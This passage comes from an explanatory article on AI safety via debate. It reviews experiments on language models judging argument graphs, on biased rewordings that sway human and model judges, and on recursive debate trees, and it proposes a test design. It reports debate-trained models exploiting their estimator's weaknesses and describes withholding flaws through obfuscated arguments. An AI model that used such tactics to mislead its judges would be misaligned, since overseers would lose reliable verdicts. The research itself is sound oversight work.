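These scores don't correspond to grounded acceptance. In the full bridge graph, T scores 0.23. On the path T, A2, D2, E, it scores 0.31, and the grounded rule rejects it. If we delete E from the full graph, the grounded rule accepts T, but its score is only 0.28. A rejected thesis can therefore outscore an accepted one, so a model that reproduced QuAD rankings perfectly could still be wrong about which theses the grounded rule accepts.

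Sanayei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Debate | Arguments | Plain instructions | Three worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debatepedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
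| Play, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Play, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Play, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

With plain instructions, the models' rankings agreed little with QuAD's ranking of the graph. Worked examples raised agreement, which was higher for short debates than for long ones. A second measure, which compares arguments two at a time, reached 0.42 on Debatepedia. Ignoring ties, the models put about 71% of pairs in the same order as QuAD, compared with 50% for guessing.

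The order of the arguments also mattered, although it doesn't affect a score computed from the graph. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the links and gave them to Llama 3 70B again, with worked examples. Its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently been relying on the order of the conversation to work out which arguments responded to which.

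They also asked the models to list the links. The prompts that produced the most accurate lists also tended to produce the best rankings, which suggests that many of the ranking errors began with a missed or invented attack. Current models are far stronger than these four, and larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones, so the correlations are probably out of date. The shuffling test would still be an easy way to check any model that judges debates.

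### When computing over a graph beats asking directly

Once a model has supplied the graph, a program can do the rest of the computation. Han and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on six collections of debates, with 2,186 yes-or-no questions. These included whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, whether a reply changed someone's mind on an online forum, and whether one side of a public debate gained more support from the audience. The complete answer is the recorded outcome, which is not always the verdict the arguments deserve, since an audience may reward the weaker case.

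In their method, a language model writes arguments from each speaker's point of view, links them to the proposed outcome or to one another, and scores both the arguments and the links. A program then computes the outcome's strength using a method related to QuAD. The outcome's starting score comes from a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each option instead of text.

| Method | Accuracy |
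|---|---|
| Language model, asked directly | 74.4% |
| Decision model, asked directly | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier graph method | 64.6% |
| New method, neutral starting score | 74.8% |
| New method, starting from the decision model's estimate | 78.4% |
| Language model reading the new method's graph | 75.1% |

The graph beat the best direct judgment only when the computation started from that judgment. With a neutral start, the graph did worse than the decision model alone, and ArgLLM did much worse than either direct method. These results suggest that the quality of the graph matters more than having one.

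The graph answered 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly than the decision model did, and the gain came from questions where the decision model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones, a net loss of 8, so the other questions must account for a net gain of 39. The computation itself also helped, since a language model given the same graph, scores and starting estimate was 3.3 points less accurate than the program.

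Han and colleagues' fact-checking results show a similar pattern for grounded acceptance, with the benchmarks' labels as the complete answer. Their best scores on two benchmarks were only 0.5 and 1 point above those of a decision model that read the same documents without a graph. When each claim had ten documents, the grounded rule accepted all ten for 82% of the claims in one benchmark and 93.5% in the other.

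A third benchmark, CONFACT, has more conflicting sources. Using grounded acceptance on every claim beat the decision model by 8.5 points when the rule excluded at least one document, and by 2.5 points when it excluded none. Adding only the list of accepted documents to the final model's input lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.7%, while adding both the list and the documents' credibility scores raised it to 80.3%.

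### The same evidence in different words

The argument from optimal play requires the judge to rule correctly at the end of the path. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much presentation can shift that ruling. They used four detective stories with published solutions, so the complete answer is the culprit named in the solution. One model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story.

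The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side kept returning to its opening point, used fallacies, used technical jargon, or argued at greater length. The first three styles kept the original facts, although the fallacies changed the reasoning that connected them. The longer version added another reason.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. They chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side had the rewritten arguments and 49.7% when its opponent had them. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The three styles that added no new reason had estimated shifts of 7.1 to 9.2 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Because nobody judged two versions of a debate, the experiment measures the shift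 across the group but can't show how many people would have changed their ruling.

Liu and colleagues also report how six language models ruled on every version. With the longer versions excluded, a model's ruling differed from its ruling on the original debate in 72 of 288 cases (25%). This rate is inflated because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it won over at least one of the six models and lost none, which guarantees a rate of at least one in six. Ordinary debates would probably produce fewer reversals, but debaters trained to win would have a reason to look for wording that produces more.

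### Has anyone judged a whole debate tree?

No published experiment appears to have expanded a recursive debate in full, judged every branch, and compared the result with rulings on single paths. The physics puzzles debated in 2020 had known answers, but the researchers drew only parts of the argument trees.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran an experiment close to the first half of such a test. It built small trees of claims about movie reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review or the rest of the tree. It scored the judgments against whether the main claim was true of the review. People who judged the main claim without any supporting steps did no better than chance. Combining judgments on one or two levels of steps did better across a range of settings. But no debaters chose a path through the trees, so the experiment can't show whether one path would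 have been enough.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models (about a billion parameters each) to play prover-estimator debate on reading comprehension questions. A stronger model checked the claim at the end of each path. The training failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or on exchanges that conveyed no information.

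Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and argue that small scale is not the only cause. Their experiment can't settle the point, because the models were tiny and the estimator was rewarded for accurate probabilities instead of for the prover's losses. They also checked only the path each debate took, so the results for the rest of the tree are unknown.

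### A design for a direct test

A direct test could combine these pieces:

1. **Choose closed material.** In a detective story with a published solution, all the evidence is in the text, so people can search it for arguments that the debaters missed.
2. **Build and freeze the tree.** Models split each claim into nine subclaims over three levels, which gives 729 claims at the bottom. Other models and people look for gaps before anyone starts debating.
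3. **Judge everything.** Several people judge each bottom claim without knowing the main question, and a program combines their answers into the full-tree verdict.
4. **Run single-path debates on the same tree.** New judges see one path each. Debaters choose some of the paths and a program chooses others at random.

The records would then let us separate three sources of error. If a judge disagrees with the panel about the claim at the end of the path, the judge is at fault. If they agree about that claim but the path verdict still differs from the full-tree verdict, the path did not include the flaw. If the two verdicts agree but contradict the published solution, the error is in the tree, either in a bottom claim or in the rule for combining them.

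The random paths provide a baseline. Suppose a claim is true when most of its nine subclaims are true, and a debater supports a false claim by saying that six of the nine are true at each of three levels. At least two of those six must be false, so ρ is 3. Li and colleagues' theorem then implies that a random path exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/27. If all nine subclaims must be true instead, ρ is 9 and the minimum falls to 1/729. Both trees have 729 bottom claims, so comparing them would test whether the difficulty depends on ρ and not just on size.

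Researchers can then compare the share of false claims that a trained opponent exposes in one path with the random rate. That share estimates how often an opponent with a winning line finds it, which determines how much a judge can infer from an opponent's silence. About 100 false claims would give an estimate to within roughly 10 percentage points. With 729 bottom claims per tree, this takes 72,900 judgments even if only one person judges each claim. Trees with five subclaims per level would need 12,500. The test should also include true claims, to measure how often an honest debater loses.

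Experimenters could also vary how well the debaters plan. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a system that builds a tree of possible attacks and replies before the debate. It scores each argument by the worst result the opponent could force, which is backward induction over a limited number of moves. If such planning helped opponents find the flaw more often, the verdict on a single path would be better evidence of the verdict on the whole graph.

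Finally, experimenters could plant a single flaw in a tree where every subclaim must be true, and control which debaters know where it is. If only the debater defending the claim knows, the test measures withholding. If both debaters know that a flaw exists but not where, the tree is an obfuscated argument. The opponent then has no clue to the flaw's location and should reach it on about one path in 729, however well it debates.
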